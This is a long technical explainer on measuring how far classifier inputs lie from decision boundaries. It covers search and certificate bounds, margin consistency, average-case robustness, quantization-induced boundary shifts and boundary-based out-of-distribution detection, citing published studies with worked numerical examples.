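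We fix this by requiring that no outside class scores higher than the tied classes, which makes the calculation a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. In this example, raising the third input value by 0.1 brings D's score level with theirs, and the distance becomes √(0.25 + 0.01) = 0.510. Checking this requirement also identifies the inactive tie at x3.

For a neural network, the gradients of the logit differences replace the rows of A. The result is a first-order estimate, and a search can repeat the same calculation at each step.

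### Search gives an upper bound

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeats the first-order calculation:

1. At the current point, compute the estimated distance to the boundary with every rival class.
2. Move to the nearest estimated boundary.
3. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise, recompute the gradients and repeat.

Extending the total change by a final 2% ensures that the point crosses the boundary. Once a search finds an input with a different predicted class at distance d, the true distance can't exceed d. It may be much smaller, because the method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the nearest boundary point.

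Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. For a small network on CIFAR-10, the average change was 3% of the image's norm with DeepFool and 13% with the fast gradient sign method, so a weak search can make a classifier look more than four times as robust. A slower optimisation method gave 3.9% and took more than 7 seconds per image, compared with 0.22 seconds for DeepFool.

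Mouton changed DeepFool to measure distance more accurately. The original stops once it crosses the boundary, but the modified version can step back toward it. It also takes only a fraction of each step, keeps pixel values within the range of the data, and stops when the distance estimate converges. In the toy example with a gap of 2 − t − t², the first full step reaches t = 2, which is twice the true distance. Further full steps move back to 1.2, then 1.012, then 1.00005.

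Smaller steps found nearer boundary points but needed more iterations. Mouton also recorded the difference between the two highest scores at the final point, because a search can stop before they tie. A point with a small difference is close to the boundary as measured by the scores, but its distance from the input is a guaranteed upper bound on the distance to the boundary only if the predicted class has changed.

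### Certificates give a lower bound

A lower bound on the distance requires a limit on how fast the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r changes the function's value by at most Lr. If the gap z_a − z_b is m and has Lipschitz constant L, closing it requires a move of at least m/L. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, picture this as a cone with its tip at the current gap and sides of slope L, where the gap can't reach zero before the cone does.

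*Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) uses one Lipschitz constant, L, for the whole vector of logits. In the Euclidean norm, the guaranteed distance is m/(√2 L), where m is the logit margin, because the nearest tie is m/√2 away in logit space and the logits move at most L times as far as the input. In the ℓ∞ norm, the guaranteed distance is m/(2L), because one logit can fall by L times the input change while the other rises by the same amount.

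*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) considers networks whose layers before the logits have a combined Lipschitz constant of 1. Features in these networks never move farther than the input does, so the distance to the boundary in last-layer feature space is a lower bound on the distance in input space. The feature distance is the logit gap divided by the norm of the weight difference. This lower bound is not guaranteed for an ordinary network. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* describes Lipschitz-margin training, which estimates the Lipschitz constant during training and aims for a chosen guaranteed distance.

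A constant that holds for all inputs is usually too cautious. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, point out that an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores within each region and sharp transitions between regions. The global constant reflects only the sharp transitions. Their bound uses the steepest gradient within a ball of radius R around the input:

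d ≥ min( gap / (largest gradient norm within R), R )

The bound can't exceed the ball's radius R, because nothing is known about the gradient outside the ball. A small ball therefore limits the guarantee, while a large one may include steep areas that weaken it, so the best R lies in between. With several rival classes, the guarantee is the smallest of their bounds. In the paper's experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. For linear scores, the gradient is the same everywhere, and the bound equals the exact distance.

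The toy example shows how the methods relate to each other. The true distance is 1, and for the global constant we assume t ranges from −3 to 3.

| Method | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constant | 0.286 | Lower bound |
| Local Lipschitz constant, best R | 0.781 | Lower bound |
| First-order estimate | 2 | Neither |
| Search, first crossing | 2 | Upper bound |
| Search, two more steps | 1.012 | Upper bound |

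The best lower and upper bounds put the true distance between 0.781 and 1.012. Such bounds also let us rank two inputs when their ranges don't overlap. For example, an input with a distance between 0.2 and 0.45 must be closer to the boundary than one with a distance between 0.5 and 0.9. If the ranges overlap, the order is uncertain, even if the search found a shorter distance for one of the inputs.

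Proving a good local bound is hard for deep networks. Hein and Andriushchenko derived bounds for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and say that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. Weng and colleagues sample gradients near the input and estimate the largest with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Their score, CLEVER, can be computed for large networks, but it estimates a lower bound without guaranteeing one, and it can exceed the true distance if the samples miss a steep area.

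### Why corrupted training images lie close to the boundary

Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, searched for actual boundary points. For each image, they ran a separate search against each of the nine rival classes and kept the shortest distance. Each search used an optimiser to minimise the Euclidean distance to a point where the two classes' scores differed by at most 0.001, which they counted as a tie. They ran about 8.9 million searches for each of the two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 240 processor cores.

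They trained networks of different sizes on clean data and on two kinds of corrupted data. In one kind, some images had wrong labels. In the other, random noise with the same mean and spread replaced some images, but the labels stayed the same. They corrupted 20% of the data for MNIST and 10% for CIFAR-10. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly.

The average distance to the boundary grew with network size for every type of image. Within the same network, mislabelled images and noise images were closer to the boundary than clean ones. Mislabelled images also reduced the distance between clean images and the boundary, while noise images had little effect on it.

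Theunissen and colleagues explain the effect of wrong labels geometrically. If the network classifies two training images with different labels as labelled, a boundary must pass between them, so neither can be farther from the boundary than it is from the other image. For example, a handwritten 3 labelled as an 8 lies among many correctly labelled 3s, so the boundary must pass close to it. In MNIST, the clean and mislabelled images closest to the boundary were also close to one another, but this pattern was weaker in CIFAR-10.

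This can't explain the noise images in MNIST, which are far from every other image. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that training does little to push the boundary farther from such isolated images. A short distance can therefore mean that an image lies between two classes, that its label is wrong, or that it is unlike the rest of the data. An average distance also depends on the mix of images, and a few very large values can pull it above the typical distance.

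*The Missing Margin* describes the constrained search as the most precise method available. In Mouton's later tests on other networks, however, the modified DeepFool found nearer boundary points than the same optimiser whenever DeepFool took less than full steps. The distances in *The Missing Margin* may therefore be somewhat too long, though this alone would not explain why they differ consistently between clean and corrupted images.

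### Measuring only along directions in which the data varies

The nearest boundary point may be an input that would never occur. For example, the border pixels of MNIST digits are black in all the training images, but changing them can still alter the predicted class. To exclude such changes, Mouton and colleagues use principal component analysis to find the few directions that account for most of the variation in the training images, and allow only changes along those directions.

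In the first-order formula, the gradient is projected onto the chosen directions, the rows of a matrix P:

d ≈ (z_a − z_b) / ‖P ∇(z_a − z_b)‖

Suppose the gap is 1 and the gradient has length 3 along the chosen directions and 4 at right angles to them. The ordinary estimate is 1/5 = 0.2, and the constrained estimate is 1/3 ≈ 0.333. Projection never lengthens the gradient, so the constrained estimate is never smaller than the ordinary one. Mouton and colleagues repeat the step for their final measurements, as in DeepFool.

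They tested whether networks with larger average distances on training images also had higher accuracy on new images. The benchmark has 550 networks in eight groups, and the constrained search used between three and eight directions. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Distance | Average correlation with test accuracy |
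|---|---|
| Ordinary input distance | 0.24 |
| Feature distance, first layer | 0.51 |
| Constrained input distance | 0.66 |

The choice of directions mattered far more than the precision of the measurement. Measuring the ordinary distance more accurately would not have fixed its weak correlation. Mouton found that the average correlation was 0.24 when the distance was measured with the first-order estimate, 0.26 with a full-step search and 0.19 with a more precise quarter-step search.

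The constrained distance did not have the higher correlation in every group. In one, its correlation was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary distance. The trend also varied with network depth, so networks with the same constrained distance could have different accuracies. The constrained distance can't guarantee robustness either, because it ignores most possible changes, including changes an attacker could make to the border pixels.

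### Boundary distance in subspaces of growing dimension

A single distance describes only the nearest boundary point. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) also measures how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each image, the researchers searched for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two network designs, with one network of each design trained normally and the other trained adversarially, which includes deliberately altered images.

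The distance grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, and most of the growth came in the first few. For one ordinarily trained network, a change of Euclidean size 0.25 along the first direction cut accuracy from 95% to 2%. A change of the same size along the tenth direction still cut it to 10%. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 91% to 80% along the first direction and did not fall along the tenth.

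Paiton and colleagues then searched for the boundary along random directions within the space spanned by the first few of the original directions, or by all 50. The boundary was usually not much farther away between the original directions than along them. An image can therefore be close to a boundary across a large, continuous set of directions, which is evidence against the idea that inputs with altered predictions are isolated points or lie behind narrow spikes in the boundary.

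The reported average distances leave out boundary points with pixel values outside the allowed range, so they describe only directions with a reachable boundary. For the ordinarily trained network, as few as 40% of the random directions gave a valid point. On MNIST, where most pixels are already fully black or white, the ordinarily trained network's boundary was out of range about 90% of the time in the six-dimensional spaces around images.

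Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter, and in most cases it increased the number of classes near an image. If S is a chosen pair, a short distance to the nearest boundary of any kind may therefore be a poor estimate of the distance to the boundary of S.

### When a distance estimate fails

A gradient close to zero makes the first-order estimate very large. Elsayed and colleagues cap the loss and add a small constant, such as one millionth, to the denominator. The constant prevents division by zero, but a gap of 1 with a zero gradient still gives an estimate of a million. The largest possible Euclidean distance between two MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1 is √784 = 28, so any estimate above 28 is wrong. The distance to the nearest image that the classifier assigns to another class gives a tighter upper limit, because the boundary must lie between the two images.

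A search can also settle on a boundary point that is not the nearest. A distance that changes with the starting point or step size is a sign of this. Running the search several times and keeping the shortest distance helps, but agreement between runs doesn't prove that the distance is the minimum. If the top two scores still differ noticeably at the final point, the search has instead failed to reach the boundary.

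The nearest point on the decision boundary may require pixel values outside the allowed range. In the earlier example with a gap of 2 and a weight difference of (3, 4), the shortest change lowers the two pixels by 0.24 and 0.32. If the second pixel is at 0.1, it can fall by only 0.1. Clipping it at zero leaves a gap of 0.88, so the clipped point is not on the boundary. The shortest allowed change lowers the first pixel by 0.533 and the second by 0.1, which raises the distance from 0.4 to 0.543. A search should therefore apply the limits at every step and check the scores after clipping. Clipping also changes the direction of a move. Paiton and colleagues found that two earlier studies of boundary directions relied on perpendicular directions that were no longer perpendicular after clipping.

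The choice of norm can change which of two inputs is nearer the boundary. For example, if the logits are linear and two inputs each have a gap of 1, with gap gradients of (3, 4) and (5, 0), both have a Euclidean distance of 0.2. The first is nearer in the ℓ∞ norm, at 0.143 against 0.2, and the second is nearer in the ℓ1 norm, at 0.2 against 0.25. Rescaling the pixels also changes the distances, so they are comparable only if the inputs use the same scale.

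None of these norms measures how different two images look to a person. In one example from Paiton and colleagues, an image of a ship changed by a Euclidean distance of 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while an image of a horse changed by slightly more, 1.2, was still clearly a horse.

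## Using output scores to judge robustness

Searching for the nearest boundary point takes many passes through the network for every input, while computing the logit margin takes one. The margin can stand in for input distance if it ranks inputs in the same order as the distance does, even if the two aren't proportional.

### Margin consistency

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a classifier margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller logit margin also has the smaller input distance. An input is fragile if its input distance is at most a chosen tolerance ε, and robust otherwise. They prove that a classifier is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some cut-off on the logit margin perfectly separates fragile from robust inputs.

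In a margin-consistent classifier, the logit margin of the fragile input farthest from the boundary can serve as the cut-off, because every fragile input is at or below it and every robust input is above it. Conversely, suppose the margin puts two inputs in the wrong order. If ε equals the smaller of their two distances to the boundary, only the nearer input is fragile, but it has the larger margin, so any cut-off that flags it also flags the robust one.

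Real classifiers are margin-consistent only to a degree, which Kendall's rank correlation measures. It is the number of pairs in the same order under both quantities, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the four example inputs had these distances in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Input | Logit margin | Input distance |
|---|---|---|
| x2 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0.043 | 0.01 |
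| x4 | 0.916 | 0.05 |
| x3 | 2.015 | 0.03 |

Four inputs make six pairs. Five pairs are in the same order and one, x3 and x4, is reversed, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Whether the reversal matters depends on the tolerance. At ε = 0.02, only x1 and x2 are fragile, and a cut-off of 0.5 separates them from the other two. At ε = 0.04, x3 is fragile too, and any cut-off high enough to catch it also wrongly flags x4.

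The reversal occurs because the logit gap closes at an average rate of 67 per unit of distance at x3 but only 18 at x4. A theorem in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) relates the robustness radius to the margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant, so margins alone can rank inputs in the wrong order of robustness when that constant varies. An upper limit on the rate for the whole network doesn't prevent this, because a limit of 100, for example, would allow both 67 and 18.

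### Evidence from 32 robustly trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 13 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with a hundred classes. All were trained to resist adversarial changes, and most came from RobustBench, a public collection of such models. The researchers estimated input distance by running an attack called FAB on all 10,000 test images. FAB looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted class, and they set no limit on the size of that change.

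They checked these distances against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. A network's accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 (about 3% of the pixel range) should equal the share of images that are both correctly classified and estimated to lie more than 8/255 from the boundary. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

| Networks | Kendall correlation | AUC | False alarms |
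|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, DI0 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, XU80 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |

AUC is the chance that an image that is fragile at ε = 8/255 has a smaller logit margin than a robust one. The last column is the share of robust images that a cut-off flags when it is set to flag 95% of the fragile ones. Even in the best case, this cut-off flags about one robust image in eight and misses one fragile image in twenty. The margin is therefore good enough for choosing which images to search properly, but not for certifying any of them as robust.

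The pattern held for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness in the Euclidean norm, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.80. Five networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, had correlations from 0.63 to 0.78 on 1,000 images.

A network's overall robustness doesn't indicate whether its margins are reliable. XU80 had 64% accuracy under attack, the third highest of the CIFAR-10 networks, while a CIFAR-100 network with only 19% accuracy under attack had a correlation of 0.83. Both exceptions were trained with methods that directly increase input distance. That may be why their margins are less reliable, but two networks are too few to tell.

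Dividing each logit gap by the norm of the weight difference gives the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, but this raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.32 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.45 for XU80. Most of the misordering must therefore arise before the last layer. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency occurs when the earlier layers stretch distances towards the boundary by about the same factor everywhere. Their evidence is that the feature-space distance between an image and its nearest altered counterpart correlated with both the input distance and the logit margin.

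For the two exceptions, DI0 and XU80, they trained a small network to predict input distance from the last-layer features. The network had five layers of 512 units. They used 5,000 training images whose distances they had already estimated by attack, and set aside a fifth of them for validation. The predicted distance, or pseudo-margin, had a correlation with input distance of 0.57 for DI0 and 0.62 for XU80. The false-alarm rate fell from 83% to 51% for DI0 and 33% for XU80. The features therefore contained information about distance that was not in the logit margin, although a 51% false-alarm rate is still high.

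### Later tests and ordinarily trained networks

Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, applied the idea to 143 microscope slides of lung tumours. They report Kendall correlations between logit margins and distances in feature space of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. Some correlation is expected because feature distance is itself computed from the logit gaps. The result adds little evidence about input distance.

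Ngnawé and colleagues did not test ordinarily trained networks. They argue that input distance may not be meaningful in these networks because every image is close to a boundary. Paiton and colleagues found this to be true of nearly every image in an ordinary network. If nearly every input is fragile at the chosen tolerance, a cut-off has few robust inputs to separate from the fragile ones. Long training may also weaken margin consistency, because it draws the features of each class towards a single point, an effect known as neural collapse.

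The closest later evidence on ordinary networks comes from mild image changes rather than attacks. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, altered each image in six ways: a 2° rotation, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. They counted how many of the six left the predicted class unchanged. The Spearman correlation (another rank correlation) between this count and the logit margin ranged from 0.40 to 0.68 across configurations, with a mean of 0.55. Many images tie because the count has only seven possible values, and these ties make a high correlation harder to reach.

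The margin works moderately well here because the alterations move the logits by amounts almost unrelated to the margin. In the convolutional networks, the correlation between the margin and the size of the logit change was −0.02. If the logits of all images move by similar amounts, images with small margins tend to change class first.

Kalita and Singh also turn the margin into a guarantee. An alteration can change the class only if it moves the logits at least as far as the nearest tie, which is the logit margin divided by √2. Their procedure is:

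1. Apply all six alterations to 1,000 unlabelled images, and record √2 times the largest logit movement for each image.
2. Sort the results. For a 5% error limit, use the 951st smallest as the cut-off.
3. Certify a new image if its logit margin exceeds the cut-off.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 images, the probability that it is certified and then changes class is at most 5%. The guarantee held in all 84 runs. On average, 23% of images were certified, and 0.02% of all images were certified and then changed class.

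Meeting the 5% limit is weaker evidence for the cut-off when few images pass it. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, only 1.2% of images passed the cut-off, so the limit would have held even if all of them had changed class. The low rate of observed class changes is better evidence that the cut-off works. Corrupting the CIFAR-10 images reduced the share that passed to between 0.02% and 0.8%.

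Output scores can fail completely as a measure of robustness when images are deliberately attacked. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, chosen to maximize the error rather than minimize the change. A clean image then had a higher top probability than an attacked one only about 2% of the time. Any attacked image that changed class is still within 8/255 per pixel value of its original, which the network classifies differently, so it is fragile by definition. The altered images that Ngnawé and colleagues examined had very small logit margins, but they were made with FAB, which searches for the nearest class change and so finds points close to the boundary.

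### Chosen classes and divergence scores

These correlations compare the top-two margin with the distance to the nearest boundary of any kind. For a chosen set S, the relevant comparison is between the subset gap and the distance to the active boundary of S, and the two comparisons can disagree. Suppose that A leads at two inputs and that the first-order distances are accurate:

| | Gap to B | Distance to B | Gap to C | Distance to C |
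|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second input | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |

C is the nearest rival at both inputs, and the input with the smaller score gap to C is also closer to the boundary with C, so ranking the inputs by gap gives the right order for the nearest boundary. For S = {A, B}, ranking by gap gives the wrong order, because the first input has the larger gap to B but is only half as far as the second from the boundary between A and B.

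Ngnawé and colleagues checked each predicted class separately. In a strongly margin-consistent network, the correlation was high for every class, while in a weakly consistent one it varied considerably. Even in the strongly consistent network, a high correlation for class A doesn't establish a high correlation for the pair A and B, because A has a boundary with every rival class.

The results also apply to any score that rises whenever the logit margin does, because Kendall's correlation depends only on order. For a fixed pair of classes that includes the predicted class, the confusion distance has the same correlation as the logit difference, but divergence scores can have a different one. With the distances assumed above for x1 to x4, KL(u‖p) puts three pairs of inputs in the right order and three in the wrong order, so its correlation with input distance is 0, compared with 0.67 for the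 logit margin. Most of this drop comes from x2's outside mass.

### Average-case robustness

Input distance describes the most damaging change of a given size, but sensor noise doesn't specifically push inputs toward the boundary. *Efficient Estimation of Average-Case Robustness for Multi-Class Classification* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) defines average-case robustness as the probability that an input keeps its predicted class after random noise is added. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each input value.

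If the only nearby boundary is flat and at Euclidean distance d, the probability that an input keeps its class under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.5. An image just 0.2 from the boundary keeps its class 97.7% of the time, because the noise typically moves it only about 0.1 toward or away from the boundary. A classifier can therefore tolerate large random noise but be vulnerable to a much smaller deliberate change.

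Inputs at the same distance from the boundary can also differ in average-case robustness. An input with one flat boundary at distance σ keeps its class 84% of the time. With nine mutually perpendicular boundaries at that distance, it keeps its class 21% of the time.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a related definition that is based on the true class and counts a tie as a failure. Because it is based on the true class, a confidently misclassified image can score near 0 under this definition and near 1 under Han and colleagues' definition.

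The direct way to estimate average-case robustness is to classify many noisy copies. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 copies per image for a stable result, so they derived a formula instead. For predicted class a and each rival i, compute the first-order distance in units of σ:

t_i = (z_a − z_i) / (σ ‖∇(z_a − z_i)‖)

Noise pushes the input towards each rival's boundary by a normally distributed amount. The correlation between the amounts for two rivals is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The estimate is the probability that every amount stays below its t_i. For example, if two boundaries are at distances σ and 2σ and their gradients are perpendicular, the estimate is 0.841 × 0.977 = 0.82. If the gradients point the same way, noise must cross the nearer boundary before the farther one, so the estimate is 0.84.

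The formula is exact for linear scores. For networks, Han and colleagues offer a Taylor estimator, which uses the logits and gradients at the input, and an MMSE estimator, which averages them over noisy copies of the input. They compared both with the results from 10,000 noisy copies on four image datasets, and MMSE was slightly more accurate. Errors grew with σ because a flat approximation of the boundary gets worse farther from the input. In more robust networks, the errors stayed small over a wider range of noise.

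Classifying noisy copies of 50 images on a graphics processor took 20 minutes, compared with 2 seconds for Taylor and 6 seconds for MMSE. These times imply that Taylor is roughly 600 times faster and MMSE roughly 200 times faster, far more than the 35 and 17 times that the paper states.

A simpler approximation replaces the multivariate normal probability with 1/(1 + Σ exp(−t_i)). Han and colleagues found that it tracked the full calculation closely on a CIFAR-10 network, but in the example with perpendicular gradients it gives 0.67 instead of 0.82. Replacing each t_i in this formula with the plain logit gap gives exactly the top softmax probability, so as a measure of average-case robustness, softmax ignores both the steepness of the gaps and the angles between boundaries.

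In their experiments, softmax probability correlated only weakly with average-case robustness in a non-robust network, and only mildly even in robust networks. They also trained a small network to tell images with high average-case robustness from those with low. It was 92% accurate, compared with 58% when softmax probability defined the two groups. That test shows how easy each grouping is to recognise from the image, not how well softmax predicts robustness, so the correlations are more direct evidence.

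The type of disturbance matters as well as its size. Kalita and Singh's convolutional networks changed their predicted class for 21.7% of CIFAR-10 images after JPEG compression, but for only 2.8% after the brightness change, even though compression moved the images half as far in Euclidean distance. An estimate of robustness to Gaussian noise may therefore be a poor guide to robustness to compression.

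### When the boundary moves instead of the input

A boundary can also shift while the input stays fixed. Quantization rounds a network's weights to fewer bits to save memory and computation, which changes the logits slightly. Kiselev estimates how far the boundary between the top two classes moves near an input, and compares the shift with the input's first-order distance to that boundary. If rounding changes the logit gap from g to g′:

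shift / distance = (|g′ − g| / ‖∇g‖) / (|g| / ‖∇g‖) = |g′ − g| / |g|

The gradient cancels, so computing the ratio for a single input requires only the logits before and after rounding. If rounding lowers x4's gap from 0.916 to 0.616, the ratio is 0.33 and A still scores higher than B. If it lowers x1's gap of 0.043 by 0.05, the ratio is 1.16 and B scores higher. The two classes change order exactly when the ratio exceeds 1 and the change is towards the rival.

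Kiselev measured the normalised shift on calibration data and compared it with the share of decisions that changed on held-out data. The correlations were 0.94 on digits, 0.98 on MNIST and 0.96 on Fashion MNIST, all sets of small images. They were calculated across quantized models, not across inputs. Coarser rounding increases both the shift and the share of changed decisions, so high correlations are expected and don't show that the ratio can identify the inputs whose decisions will change.

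The margin is a good guide to which decisions a small disturbance will change, but large disturbances also affect inputs with larger margins. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, rounding the weights to 6 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.29 percentage points but changed 5.3% of decisions. About 92% of the changed decisions were in the low-margin band, the fifth of held-out images with the smallest logit gaps, where 24.5% of decisions changed. In a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment, the band contained nearly 100% of the changed decisions at 6 bits, 67% at 4 bits and 41% at 3 bits.

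Kiselev also used these measurements to choose the number of bits. One rule was to use the fewest bits that kept accuracy and the share of changed decisions within set limits. A boundary-aware rule also limited how much the boundary moved.

| Dataset | Bits, accuracy rule | Decisions changed | Bits, boundary-aware rule | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 0.94% | 8 | 0.22% |
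| MNIST | 3 | 3.47% | 4 | 1.20% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 | 6.77% | 5 | 1.70% |

The boundary-aware rule changed fewer decisions, but it also used more bits, so a stricter limit on changed decisions might have worked as well. When Kiselev held the number of bits fixed at 4 and added a boundary term to the rounding objective, the share of images in the band whose top two classes swapped order fell only from 36.0% to 35.6%, with some loss of accuracy. At 3 bits, adding the term increased that share.

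### Testing an output score before relying on it

Whether a score can replace input distance has to be tested on the classifier in question, using the intended S, norm and tolerance.

1. **Measure both quantities on a sample.** Compute the logit margin, or the subset gap for a chosen S, and search for the nearest point of the same boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only 500 images to find a cut-off, then used it to estimate accuracy under attack for the whole test set. The estimates were accurate for strongly margin-consistent networks but not for DI0 and XU80.

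2. **Compute Kendall's correlation for each pair of classes.** With ten classes, 500 images leave an average of 11 for each of the 45 pairs. At that size, unrelated rankings often give correlations of around 0.2 in either direction, and about one time in twenty they go beyond 0.46. With 100 images per pair, that limit falls to 0.13. If the correlation for a pair is weak, keep searching for its boundary directly or train a pseudo-margin.

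3. **Set the cut-off on held-out inputs.** To catch at least 95% of fragile inputs on average, take 200 fragile inputs that played no part in choosing the score and use the 191st smallest margin. This assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution. Changing the temperature, retraining or quantizing the network requires a new cut-off.

4. **Report the fragile inputs that the cut-off misses.** Count them on a further set of inputs, and give the false-alarm rate alongside. If 12 of 200 fragile inputs are above the cut-off, the miss rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%. A search can overestimate distance and so label a fragile input robust, which means the true number of misses may be higher.

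## Using closeness as a sign of uncertainty

Closeness to the boundary can also help predict whether a classifier's answer is wrong. A system can then withhold doubtful answers, return several possible classes or pass the input to a person. This works only to the extent that errors occur near the boundary, but two common causes of error also affect inputs far from it.

### Ambiguity, lack of knowledge and closeness

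An input is ambiguous if more than one class is a reasonable answer, like a pen stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) gives the example of a digit classifier given an image of clothing. Closeness to the boundary differs from both kinds of uncertainty. It depends on where the particular classifier divides its classes, and another classifier trained on the same data may divide them elsewhere.

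Each of the three can occur without the other two:

- Suppose thousands of training inputs look like x4, and 70% of them have the label A. Any classifier will be wrong on about 30% of such inputs, although x4 is familiar and well inside A. It is ambiguous, but not unfamiliar or near the boundary.
- A classifier trained only on clothing sees a clear handwritten digit and gives "ankle boot" a probability of 99%. The digit is unfamiliar to the classifier, but it is not ambiguous and its scores are far from a tie. Pearce and colleagues found a network that confused digits with ankle boots.
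- A clear handwritten 3 is close to the boundary because the training set contains a nearly identical 3 labelled as an 8. People read it easily, and the classifier has seen thousands like it.

The cause of a tie can't be determined from the scores alone. A and B may tie at x2 because half of all such inputs belong to each class, or because the training data contained nothing similar and the two logits happen to be equal.

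### Why an unfamiliar input can be far from every boundary

The last layer of a classifier divides all of feature space among the known classes and leaves no region for "none of these". Training examples occupy only a small part of each region. The region continues beyond them, often without limit, and the distance to the boundary can keep growing.

Many networks use ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. If such a network has no constant terms, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies every logit by 10. The earlier chicken image's logit margin would rise from 1.2 to 12, and chicken's probability from 0.69 to 0.99999. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that scaling up an input far enough can make a ReLU network assign one class a probability close to 1.

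Pearce and colleagues argue that this view is misleading for real images, whose pixel values have a limited range. A deep network learns to respond to features that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image usually lacks those features or has them in unusual combinations, so its activations tend to be weaker. Weaker activations bring the logits closer together, as a higher temperature would. So although training doesn't require it, many unfamiliar inputs end up near a boundary.

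How well closeness to a boundary indicates uncertainty depends on how the boundaries are arranged. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on images of three digits and tested whether its softmax confidence could separate digits from clothing. The AUC was 0.986 when the network learned its last-layer weights and 0.989 when the researchers fixed those weights in evenly spread directions. With three less even arrangements, the AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.74, although accuracy on digits stayed above 99%. A classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its confidence can detect unfamiliar inputs.

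Pearce and colleagues then trained larger networks on each of five image datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar data. The average AUC was 0.877 for the top probability, 0.884 for entropy, and 0.926 for a score based on the density of training features. They attribute the 0.042 difference between entropy and density to some unfamiliar inputs falling beyond the training data in regions where the network is confident, and to some familiar inputs having low confidence because their classes overlap.

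They attribute the remaining 0.074 to feature overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce nearly the same features. No measure of distance to the boundary at that layer can tell them apart. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned largely avoided the problem, with an average AUC of 0.995 for entropy and almost 1 for density. But these tests were easy because the unfamiliar images came from unrelated datasets, such as pets for a classifier of satellite photographs.

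### Feature distance as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, built a detector, fDBD, from distances to the boundary in the last layer's feature space. For predicted class a, the score is:

average over all c ≠ a of [ (z_a − z_c) / ‖w_a − w_c‖ ] ÷ ‖h − μ‖

Here h is the input's feature vector and μ is the average feature vector of the training data. The bracketed term is the weight-normalised distance to a tie between a and c. A low score marks the input as unfamiliar.

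Liu and Qin divide the distance to the boundary by ‖h − μ‖, the distance between the input's features h and the training average μ, because the first distance tends to grow with the second. An unfamiliar input far from the average can therefore be as far from the boundary as a familiar input nearer the average. If μ is zero and the last layer has no constant terms, doubling h doubles both distances, so the score doesn't change.

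They tested two networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, each on four sets of unfamiliar images, including textures and scenes. The "missed" columns show the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, missed | ImageNet, AUC | ImageNet, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.901 | 61% | 0.820 | 67% |
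| Energy | 0.918 | 45% | 0.862 | 58% |
| Nearest training features | 0.942 | 34% | 0.850 | 54% |
| fDBD | 0.942 | 31% | 0.893 | 51% |

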